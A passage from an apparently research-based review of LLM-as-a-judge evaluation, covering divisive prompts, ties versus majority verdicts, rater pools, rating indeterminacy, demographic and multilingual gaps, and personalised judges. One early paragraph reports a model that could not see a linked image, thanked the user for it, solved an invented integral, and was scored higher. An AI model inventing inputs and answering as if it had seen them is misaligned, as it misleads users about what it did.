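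Zhang and colleagues found the same preferences in WildBench. They ranked its prompts by how much the responses were likely to divide people, then read the 50 most divisive. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. A model asked for clarification on six of them, and its response lost in five of the six.

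Some of these prompts do have a right answer, however. One user asked for the value of an integral in a picture but supplied only a web link. GPT-4 Turbo replied that it couldn't view images, asked the user to type out the integral, and scored 3 out of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image, solved an integral, and scored 8. If Claude also had only the link, it must have invented the integral, and the judge's preference for its response was an error that shouldn't be classed as a diverging preference.

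### Evidence from newer judges

These tests date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the tie test with current models. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) ran newer Qwen and Gemma models on MultiPref, but it measured how well they matched different groups of raters, not whether they recognised pairs that raters disagreed on.

The closest evidence comes from tests of judges on subjective qualities. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people rated answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the judges' agreement with people was 88% of people's agreement with each other. For the same answers, it was only 58% and 66% on two more subjective scales. The panel mixed newer judges such as Grok 4 with the much older GPT-4, so these results don't show how the best current model would do alone.

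*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges of software work, such as the short messages programmers write to describe code changes. Six people had scored each message from 0 to 4, and their scores were at least two points apart on nearly half of the messages. The newer models did not consistently match people's ratings better than the older judges from the original studies did.

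He and colleagues also explain why a judge can seem better than people on disputed items. Researchers find these items by selecting cases where the human scores conflict, which automatically lowers the measured agreement among those people. The judge's scores play no part in the selection, so it doesn't lower the judge's measured agreement in the same way. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that rater showed the same apparent advantage.

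Counting ties more generously in newer judges wouldn't show where users disagree, since a judge with coarse scores can produce many ties without identifying the answers that would divide people. In a small pilot from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini had a tie rate of 69.4% on answers from a single model. A larger panel of judges doesn't solve the problem either. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in model responses, a majority vote of eight judges matched the human choice of A, B or tie only about half the time.

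### A hundred users and two models

Suppose 100 users ask the same question. Sixty want a long answer and 40 want a short one. Model A always writes a long answer, while model C writes whichever length the user wants. All the answers are correct and well written. The judge has no information about who is asking and rates longer answers higher.

| Who is asking | Judge's verdicts | Users' own verdicts |
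|---|---|---|
| 60 users who want a long answer | 60 ties | 60 ties |
| 40 users who want a short answer | 40 wins for A | 40 wins for C |
| Win rate, with a tie as half a win | A 70%, C 30% | A 30%, C 70% |

Models A and C both write long answers for the first 60 users, so the judge and the users record ties. For the other 40, A writes a long answer and C writes a short one. The judge chooses A each time, but each of these users would choose C, so the judge ranks A above C overall while the users' own choices rank C above A.

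Checking the judge's agreement with ordinary raters would not reveal this. If a large panel drawn from the same 100 people compares a long answer with a short one, about 60% will choose the long one. The majority label is therefore "long", and the judge matches it on all 40 comparisons that have a winner. Showing the judge the answers in both orders wouldn't reveal it either, since the judge prefers the long answer in either position.

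If C's developer then trains it on the judge's verdicts, C will learn to write long answers for everyone. Its win rate against A will rise from 30% to 50%, and 40 users will get worse answers.

The example assumes that C always identifies what the user wants, perhaps from earlier conversations. If C instead guesses correctly with probability g for every user, it beats A for 40g users and loses for 60(1 − g), so it comes out ahead only if g is above 0.6. Below that, A should rank higher. But the judge doesn't distinguish good guesses from bad ones, because it marks C down every time C writes a short answer. With g = 0.8, C beats A for 32 users and loses for 12, yet the judge records 44 losses and no wins.

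### Whether a tie is the right verdict

Zhang and colleagues hold that an ideal judge would call a pair of responses a tie when people are likely to disagree about which is better. That is reasonable if a win should mean that one response is better for nearly everyone. It is less convincing when a developer must choose one default answer for users it knows nothing about. With a 60–40 split, the long answer satisfies 20 more people out of every 100 than the other, and calling a tie would discard that information.

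For a win rate, the best score for a response is the share of users who prefer it. Suppose a share p prefers the more popular of two responses. Naming that response the winner gives it a score of 1, which is too high by 1 − p. Calling a tie gives it 0.5, which is too low by p − 0.5. The two errors are equal when p is 0.75, so a tie is closer below that point and a majority verdict is closer above it. If users split 60–40, a tie is off by 10 points and a majority verdict by 40. If they split 90–10, these errors are reversed.

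Counting how many users prefer each answer doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it. Out of 100 users, 60 may slightly prefer a detailed answer while the other 40 find it unusable. Some decisions also shouldn't depend on a majority vote. A developer may want its model to refuse a request if even a small group has good reason to consider the answer dangerous. A judge that favours compliance because most people do would be applying the wrong rule, and so would one that scores every such case as a tie.

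The researchers also recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop a judge from penalising a model for a defensible policy on refusals or clarifying questions. But in the example with 100 users, it would remove the comparisons that show C's advantage and make A and C look equal. Other rating schemes keep items that raters disagree on and accept more than one answer as correct.

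### Predicting the spread of opinion

A judge could also report how it expects people to split between two responses. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to state the probability p that a randomly chosen person would prefer response B. The reward for each prediction was 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise. If 60% of people prefer B, predicting 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, while predicting 1 earns only 0.60. A model therefore gets the highest average reward by reporting its true estimate, even though each training example has just one vote.

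When Gemma-2-9B was asked for its confidence, its predicted share was typically off by about 35 percentage points, and this training reduced the error to about 28. But the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen characters, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the method would predict real people's votes. Counting every prediction above 0.5 as a win for B also reduces the predicted shares to the majority verdict.

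Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on real votes to predict a spread. Their main version gives each response a bell curve of possible rewards, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. A response that some people love and others hate should get a wide curve. The difference between two responses then has a mean of μA − μB and a variance of

σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

where ρ allows for raters' tendency to give similar responses similar scores. If the difference is between −0.5 and 0.5, the model treats it as a tie. A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 means a slight preference for A, and anything larger means a significant one. The same limits apply on the negative side for B.

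Suppose the mean difference is 0.5 in A's favour. If the standard deviation is also 0.5, the curve predicts that 48% of people will call a tie, 48% will slightly prefer A, and hardly anyone will strongly prefer either response. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that 37% will strongly prefer A and 25% will strongly prefer B. The average is the same in both cases, but the standard deviation lets the model distinguish mild agreement from real division. During training, the researchers compared predicted shares like these with the raters' actual votes.

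HelpSteer2 has a score for each response, so the researchers also trained a version that predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5. A response counts as divisive if this version predicts many 1s and many 5s. The researchers used it to find the divisive WildBench prompts.

The table compares these models with ordinary reward models on two tasks. Accuracy is how often a model favoured the response that a rater chose. Detection is the probability that a model ranked a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

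| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Predicted scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, predicting a spread improved detection by about 0.16 with no loss of accuracy. But a detection score of 0.615 means ranking the two pairs in the wrong order almost four times in ten. That may be good enough to select prompts for a person to review, but not to decide automatically which verdicts should become ties. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports similarly modest results on three other datasets, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and actual disagreement.

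Part of the difficulty is that simple choices between two responses can't determine the size of the spread, as Fang and colleagues prove. Multiplying all of a model's means and standard deviations by ten leaves its predicted choices unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' model has a fixed scale because the raters also reported ties and the strength of their preferences, but most preference datasets lack that information.

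Fang and colleagues add two labels for each response, recording whether it clears a low bar and a high bar for quality. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above the low bar and 16% place it above the high one, its mean score is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4. The method outperformed earlier reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, the added labels came from other reward models and judges, so the estimated spread may partly reflect those models rather than the users.

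A single bell curve also poorly describes people who split into two camps, because it has only one peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows several peaks, and its predictions are more likely to have more than one when HelpSteer2's raters disagree.

Even a judge that perfectly predicted the spread of users' preferences would wrongly rank model A above model C. Suppose it correctly predicts that 60% of users prefer long answers. In each of the 40 comparisons between a long answer from A and a short one from C, it gives A 0.6 points and C 0.4. With half a point each for the 60 ties, A scores 54 and C scores 46, although the users' own verdicts would give C 70. C's score is too low because the judge has no information about whether the person asking wants a short answer. It would need information about each user, which personalised judges aim to use.

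## Whose ratings a judge is checked against

In the example with 100 users, the raters came from the same 100 people. In practice, developers hire raters, who may differ from the eventual users in expertise, language or taste. The argument for replacing human ratings with a judge's scores depends on the raters still representing those users.

Developers check a judge against gold labels, the ratings they treat as correct. Each item has one gold label, usually the majority vote of several people. The people who supply the ratings are the rater pool, which might consist of crowdworkers, physicians or a benchmark's authors.

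The gold label for the two egg answers depends on who rates them, since beginners would choose the long answer and experienced cooks the short one. It also depends on the rating form, because a cook who considers both answers fine must still pick one if there is no option for "both". The way the developer merges the votes matters too. If two people choose the long answer and two choose the short one, the developer could record a tie, ask a fifth person or discard the pair.

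### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

MultiPref is well suited to comparing rater pools because two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each of its 10,461 pairs of responses. Its creators assumed that raters within a group don't vary, and left this for others to test. Jha's *Whose Gold?* tested it and found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs.

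Two raters who disagree have no majority, so Jha based the main result on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. On these pairs, the experts and crowdworkers gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. MT-Bench gave a similar result. On 246 comparisons where its authors and its recruited experts were each unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

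Yet on both datasets, expert labels and the other pool's labels put the six models in exactly the same order. To see how much this depended on the treatment of split votes, Jha also tried several rules on the whole of MultiPref:

| Treatment of a pool whose raters disagree | Pools name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Record a tie | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
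| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The top two rows count the same 265 or so reversals, but one divides them by 2,885 pairs and the other by all 10,461. Only the last rule changed the ranking. Jha considers this change an artefact, because raters in MultiPref chose B 1.78 times as often as A and the mirror-image rule did not change the ranking. Still, the reversal rate ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule, and few papers describe which rule they use.

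Reversals leave a ranking unchanged when they roughly cancel out. Suppose a model takes part in 1,000 comparisons, and crowd and expert raters pick opposite winners in 92 of them. If the crowd favours the model in 50 of these and the experts favour it in the other 42, switching from expert to crowd labels raises its win rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

Some of the reversals may have little to do with expertise. MultiPref has only two experts per pair, so it can't show how often another two experts would have reversed the verdict of the original two.

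### How many models it takes to change a ranking

An unchanged ranking of six models could mean that the choice of rater pool matters little, or that the models were too far apart to change places. Jha therefore measured how much each model's win rate changed when crowd labels replaced expert labels. The differences ranged from −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

Two neighbouring models swap places if the lower one gains enough on the higher one to close the gap between them. The difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If these differences follow a bell curve, the chance of a swap is

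P(swap) = 1 − Φ(gap/2.6)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Two models 4.3 points apart have about a 5% chance of swapping. One pair in the MultiPref ranking was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance, but it happened to keep its order.

Jha then imagined rankings with more models, spread evenly over the same range of win rates. A ranking of K models has K − 1 neighbouring pairs. If each pair swaps independently, the chance of at least one swap is 1 − (1 − P(swap))^(K − 1). With ten models, each pair has about a 20% chance of swapping, and the chance that all nine pairs keep their order is 0.8⁹, or about 0.13. The last column below gives Jha's figures, which closely match this formula.

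| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

A model that changes rank may move only one place. Swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking of 20 lowers Kendall's tau only from 1 to 0.99, but if they are the top two, the swap could change which one a customer buys.

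Jha notes that the calculation treats the changes in win rate as independent and normally distributed, and that six models are too few to test these assumptions well. Real leaderboards also tend to have clusters of closely matched models, which makes swaps more likely than they would be if the models were evenly spaced.

To support the calculation, Jha resampled the MultiPref items many times and found that the two pools' rankings differed in 28% of the resamples, which matches the figure for six models. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation assumes equal gaps of 4.0 points, whereas the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5. With those gaps, the same formula gives a probability of about 0.6. Resampling also keeps the same raters, so it measures how much the result depends on the choice of items. A new pool of raters could change the win rates in other ways.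 The exact probabilities are therefore uncertain, but a crowded leaderboard is clearly more sensitive to the choice of raters than a ranking of six well-separated models.

### Which pool a judge matches

Jha also asked whether judges agree more with experts or with crowdworkers. Three open-weight models judged each of 2,500 MultiPref pairs twice, once in each order. The agreement figures below cover only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict both times.

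| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference | Verdicts reversed by order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd. Including the inconsistent verdicts shrinks this lean toward the crowd to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it is then no longer clearly different from zero. An earlier, smaller run of Qwen3.6-27B also failed to meet the standard Jha had set in advance. Three models from two companies are too few to show how judges behave in general.

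The judge whose verdicts changed most with the order of the responses also leaned furthest towards the crowd. Jha had first thought that random errors were hiding part of the judges' lean, but withdrew that explanation because judges with fewer errors should then have leaned further. Another possible explanation, which Jha couldn't test, is that developers trained these models on preference data from crowdworkers.

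The format of the verdict mattered more than the pool. Jha had one judge rate 500 items both as a bare number and in JSON, and the two verdicts matched on only 47.2% of them.

In contrast, *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that the scores of Qwen2.5-32B had an average correlation of 0.55 with experts' scores but only 0.04 with crowdworkers'. The paper used SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities. From the smallest model in the series to the largest, which is 64 times the size, the correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05.

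The three experts' average predicted the crowd's scores as badly as the judge did. The crowd workers agreed with one another, since one worker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, but their scores didn't distinguish between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. A developer who wanted to rank the systems would therefore learn almost nothing from this crowd.

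The workers agreed with one another on the scores of individual summaries, but their scores had almost no relation to the experts' scores or to which system wrote each summary. This pattern is odd enough to raise doubts about the data. It could have arisen if someone compiling SummEval attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles, though this is only a guess. Narayanan checked that agreement within each panel matched published values, but such a mix-up would not change those values. The experts also scored the summaries twice, seeing one another's scores the second time, while the crowd scored them once. Narayanan leaves the cause open.

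A report that "the judge has a correlation of 0.55 with humans" would be true for one SummEval panel but far off for the other. Together, the two studies give no basis for assuming that judges generally agree more with experts than with crowdworkers, or the reverse.

### When a rater has two reasonable answers

Someone posts about a failed repair, and another user replies, "Well done, genius." The reply could be friendly teasing or an insult. A rater who must label it "toxic" or "not toxic" has to pick one, even if both seem reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between people with different preferences because a single careful rater can find more than one answer defensible.

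A forced-choice form lets raters pick only one answer. Raters can instead give a response set, which contains every answer they consider reasonable. For the "genius" comment, the response set would contain both labels.

Forced choice can make a worse judge look better. Suppose a website has 100 comments and, for simplicity, all its human raters think alike:

| Comments | Raters' response set | Raters' forced choice | Judge 1's forced choice | Judge 2's forced choice |
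|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 abusive | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic for 15, not toxic for 5 |
| 30 ambiguous | Both | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| 50 harmless | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |

Judge 1 agrees with the forced-choice labels on 70 comments and Judge 2 agrees on 95, so the usual check selects Judge 2. But Judge 1 is better if the website wants a moderator to see every comment that a reader could reasonably find toxic, because it flags all 50 of these comments, while Judge 2 flags only 15. Judge 1 scored badly only because it labels doubtful cases "toxic", whereas the raters label them "not toxic". A website that automatically deletes whatever the judge flags might still prefer Judge 2, which never flags an ambiguous comment.

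The forced-choice labels alone can't reveal how many ambiguous comments there are. Let t be the share of raters who label a comment toxic, and let β be the probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic" as reasonable. The share of raters whose response set includes "toxic" is then

t + β(1 − t)

If 20% of raters choose "toxic" for a comment and β is 0, the share who could call it toxic is also 20%. If β is 0.3, the share is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 44%. A website might review only comments that at least 30% of raters could call toxic. It would then review this comment in the second case but not the first, although the recorded labels are identical.

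Guerdan and colleagues tested the usual check on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. In the worst case, the judge chosen using this check performed 31% worse than the one they would have chosen using response sets.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows an important limit of the method. The researchers could ask the models for response sets, but the existing human data contained only forced choices. They therefore simulated the human response sets by trying different values of β. Each simulation used the same value for every item in a task, although real raters probably find some comments much more ambiguous than others.

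The models differed greatly in how they resolved doubtful cases. When they judged whether summaries were fluent, their own values of β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. On this task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one common measure of agreement, but choosing it added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters when to use it. If the task can't be made that clear, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets. A developer who already has forced-choice labels can ask raters to label a small sample both ways and estimate β from it. In their simulations, 100 items labeled both ways worked almost as well as response sets for every item. But response sets take raters more effort, and the method only works with a fixed list of options, not a continuous scale.

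### What merging the ratings removes

Merging several ratings into one label also makes it hard to compare a judge with a person. The median of six scores is steadier than any one person's score because one person's mistakes affect it less. If a developer compares the judge with this median but compares people only with one another, the comparison favors the judge.

He and colleagues corrected for this in their study of software judges by leaving out one rater at a time and comparing that person's scores with the median of the others'. This way, people and judges were both measured against a merged label. On all three benchmarks, the judge that had performed best in the original study agreed with the merged label less than a person did overall.

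This check needs the individual ratings, which many datasets don't provide. Narayanan examined 13 datasets that researchers use to test judges, and only SummEval allowed a full comparison of two rater pools on individual items. HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3, collected up to five ratings per item but publish only the three that agree most, so their raters appear to agree more than they did. ChaosNLI, a collection of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, gives the number of votes for each label but doesn't identify the voters.

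### Language, culture and demographic groups

Developers often know little about the people whose preferences their models learn. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of reward models and African American Language, notes that few reward datasets document who annotated them.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models to find out whose opinions judges reproduce by default. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were, each on a five-point scale. The paper compared each model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings different groups of people gave the same texts.

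The similarity scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two sets of ratings are distributed identically. When the prompt included no demographic information, the ratings of every model trained to follow instructions were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators, and closer to those of college-educated annotators than to those of annotators with less education. These models' similarity to White annotators was on average 0.047 higher than to Black annotators, which is equivalent to moving about 19% of a model's ratings one step further from Black annotators' ratings. Similarity to men and similarity to women differed by less than 0.01.

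The gaps shrink when the groups have equal numbers of annotators, although the order of the groups stays the same for instruction-trained models. All the texts were in English, and each had only about six ratings, so a group's rating of a text may come from only two or three people.

A developer might try to fill such gaps by asking a judge to answer as a member of the missing group. When Occhipinti and colleagues asked instruction-trained models to answer as a Black annotator, the models' ratings moved further from Black annotators' real ratings, by 0.033 on average. On offensiveness, the models raised their ratings by about 50% more than the real difference between Black annotators and the overall average. The researchers conclude that such prompts can't replace recruiting people from the group.

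Group differences can also come from the user's prompt. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a reward model from the Skywork series gave the same response systematically higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person than when an otherwise identical prompt mentioned a different race or gender. If the increase is the same for every response to a prompt, it can't change which response ranks highest. It would matter if a developer compared average scores across groups of users or rejected every response below a fixed score.

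Language creates larger problems. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) measured how consistent five models' verdicts were across 25 languages on five tasks. The average Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was only about 0.3. Consistency was especially poor in languages with little training text. Larger models and multilingual training didn't reliably help, but combining several judges did. Even a consistent judge could apply the same mistaken standard in all 25 languages.

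Few researchers check judges in the languages where they use them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-processing papers up to November 2025. Of 650 papers about model judges, only 33 used them as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most of those relied on a single judge. Many of the 33 compared the judge with human or reference labels, but the review counts a paper as having done so even if it checked only one language, so a study of ten languages could count with nine unchecked. Model judges are most tempting where qualified raters are scarce, but that scarcity also makes it hardest to find people who can check them.

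### Judges that agree with one another

When human raters are few or disagree, researchers may rely on agreement among several judge models instead. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, compared human raters with judge models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of disputes about freedom of expression and had it write a legal analysis of each. Three senior law students and three judge models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then scored the analyses against the Court's own reasoning. The students covered 22 cases.

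One score, from 1 to 5, measured how thoroughly the analysis handled each of four legal steps. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and also works with graded scores. The judges agreed with each other more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09, but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

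Although the students' alpha was 0.09, their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. But most scores were 4 or 5, so chance alone would often have put them that close. The judges' higher agreement didn't extend to conciseness, where alpha was 0.08 among the judges and 0.11 among the students.

The low human alpha also limits how high the judges' correlations could have been. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three students' scores has a reliability of about 0.23. The highest expected correlation with that average is the square root of its reliability, or about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about two thirds of that maximum, so it is hard to call it a failure. With so few cases and raters, the study can't establish whether the judges were wrong or the students' scores were too noisy to tell.

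There is some evidence that the judges shared a standard of their own. The students found the analyses weakest on whether the state's interference was necessary in a democratic society, a question that requires weighing practical interests against each other. For two of the three prompts given to GPT-5.4, the judges found the analyses weakest on whether the interference had a legitimate aim. But all six raters ranked the three prompts in the same order, so a developer who only wanted to choose the best prompt could have used either group's ratings.

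### Choosing one pool and disclosing it

A developer can reasonably reply that no product has to satisfy every rater. A tool that helps pharmacists check drug interactions should meet pharmacists' standards, even if the public would prefer simpler answers. For questions of fact, a representative sample of users may be the wrong raters, since most people can't tell whether a dose is safe. Combining the votes of pharmacists and the public could produce a gold label that suits neither group.

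This reply is sound as long as the developer limits its claims to the pool it chose. Pharmacists' ratings can support the claim that a judge agrees with pharmacists about drug interactions, but not that it "agrees with humans". If the company later offers the tool to patients, the ratings need checking again, though the developer may still want pharmacists to rate accuracy and patients to rate clarity, with separate labels for each.

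Jha recommends naming the pool of raters with every agreement figure and keeping each rater's labels. Narayanan also recommends that developers check whether the pool's ratings distinguish between the systems being compared, which the SummEval crowd's ratings did not. Han and colleagues disclose that the annotators in their test of 54 judges were North American and that the ratings may reflect that background.

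A useful disclosure would also cover the rating form and how ratings were merged. For a cooking assistant, it might state that three adults in Britain who rarely cook compared each pair of answers in English, that they could mark both as acceptable, and that the developer recorded a tie when neither answer won a majority. It should also include how much the raters agreed and how many pairs the developer discarded. An experienced cook who reads this can see that the judge's score for the long egg answer reflects what beginners prefer.

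## Judges built to represent different users

A developer who discloses that beginners rated the egg answers has warned experienced cooks that the scores may not suit them, but still has no scores that do. Researchers have tried four kinds of judge in place of a single fixed standard:

| Kind of judge | What it uses besides the two answers | Possible verdict on the egg answers |
|---|---|---|
| Told about the user | A profile, such as "cooks every day" | This user would choose A |
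| Shown past choices | Earlier pairs of answers and this person's choices | This user would choose A |
| Several criteria, combined | Separate scores for accuracy, detail and brevity, with a weight for each | A under one set of weights, B under another |
| Reporting a spread | Nothing | 60% for B, 40% for A |

A person's profile and past choices both help a judge predict which response that person will choose. Scoring responses on several criteria and weighting the scores differently for each user can also produce a different winner for each user, but someone has to supply the weights. A spread of preferences describes a whole population, so it can't show which answer suits the person asking.

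The example with 100 users shows how accurate a personalised judge needs to be. Model A wrote long answers for everyone, while model C wrote whichever length each user wanted, and 40 users wanted short answers. The models tie for the other 60 users, which gives each model 30 points at half a point per tie. If the judge correctly identifies what a fraction p of the 40 want, C scores 30 + 40p and beats A when p is above one half. Accuracy on users who differ from the majority therefore matters more than average accuracy. A judge that predicts "long" for everyone is right about 60 of the 100 users but wrong about all 40 who decide the ranking.

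### Telling the judge about the user

An early test gave discouraging results. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave four models descriptions of real people and asked which of two responses each person had preferred or written. GPT-4 did best, with an average accuracy of 72.5%, where guessing would give 50%. But one of the four datasets was much easier than the others because one response openly matched the description, as "I love hiking" would for a person who enjoys outdoor activities. Without that dataset, GPT-4's average falls to 65%.

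Dong and colleagues blame what they call persona sparsity, meaning that a profile often lacks the information needed to answer the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much in predicting what they like to drink. The paper's counts support this explanation. On PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings from people in 75 countries, GPT-4 was right 72.7% of the time both with the full profile (720 of 991 items) and with only its least important feature (723 of 995). GPT-4 was therefore probably predicting what most people would like. On OpinionQA, which contains answers to opinion surveys, the full profile helped a little, raising accuracy from 58.8% to 63.4%.

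Given the same profiles, people did about as well as GPT-4. On 300 survey items, a majority vote of three crowdworkers was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. When GPT-4 was also asked how certain it was, it was more accurate on the items where it reported high certainty. It was right on 80% of the OpinionQA items with a reported certainty of at least 80 out of 100, but those items made up only 16% of the total.

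Models have improved since 2024, but user profiles are still a weak point. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) separates a user's profile, which stays the same across questions, from the user's preference, which may change with each question. For example, an experienced cook may want a brief answer about eggs but a detailed one about tax.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested each step of the process with real conversations from 50 users. First, a model extracted lasting facts about each user. Human annotators found problems with 22% more of these facts than when the conversations were synthetic. The most common fault was overgeneralising, such as concluding that someone "is learning French" from one translation request. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then marked 20% to 40% more facts as relevant to a new prompt than people did.

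In the last step, people found the personalised responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, although judge models widely rated the personalised ones as better. A judge that is told about the user may therefore reward a response for using the profile, whether or not that helps the user.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges and reward models on 2,830 pairs of responses in which one met a particular user's requirements and the other deliberately avoided them. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. The models didn't receive the user's profile, so these figures measure how well general preferences predict personal ones, not how well Gemini would use information about a user. Ma and colleagues report that adding raw profiles made standard reward models less accurate, because they hadn't been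 trained on such input.

### Showing the judge one person's choices

Past choices can reveal preferences that a profile leaves out. An example prompt in *EpiPersona* (2026) lists a user's earlier conversations, with two possible responses to each and the one the user chose. The judge then has to predict which of two new responses the same user would choose. A prompt in *P-GenRM* (2026) adds basic demographic information to the user's history.

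*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task and could choose either response or "neutral". They then watched replays of their sessions and explained their choices aloud. The judge's examples came from 40 of each person's 100 pairs, and the other 60 were used to test it. In two separate calls, the judge predicted whether the person would have a preference and, if so, which response they would prefer.

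| Accuracy in predicting one person's label | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three labels | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Judges without examples, average | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judges with examples, average of 64 set-ups | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken reasons | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The last row shows the set-up the researchers recommend, with gains of 9.9 and 5.8 points. They picked it from the 64 set-ups by their results on the same test items, so some of its advantage is probably luck. The average gains of 2.8 and 1.4 points are a more cautious estimate, but they include set-ups that nobody would choose after seeing the results.

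Some of the gain comes from learning about the individual. Replacing a person's examples with someone else's lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But the effect is small, and always predicting the label a person used most often worked about as well as the average judge with examples.

The results are less encouraging on the items that matter most for minority preferences, the roughly one-fifth where the annotator's label differed from the majority's. The judges predicted the annotator's label correctly 36.7% of the time for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. Random guessing would score 33.3%, so the judges had learned very little about where a person disagrees with the majority, although they did better than a judge that always followed the majority, which would score zero. The people who disagreed with others most often were also the hardest to predict,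 so the method works best for people whom a fixed judge already represents fairly well.

Adding spoken reasons to examples of past choices raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. Adding records of clicks and reading times instead lowered it on both tasks. However, the reasons took about five times as long per item to collect as the click data.

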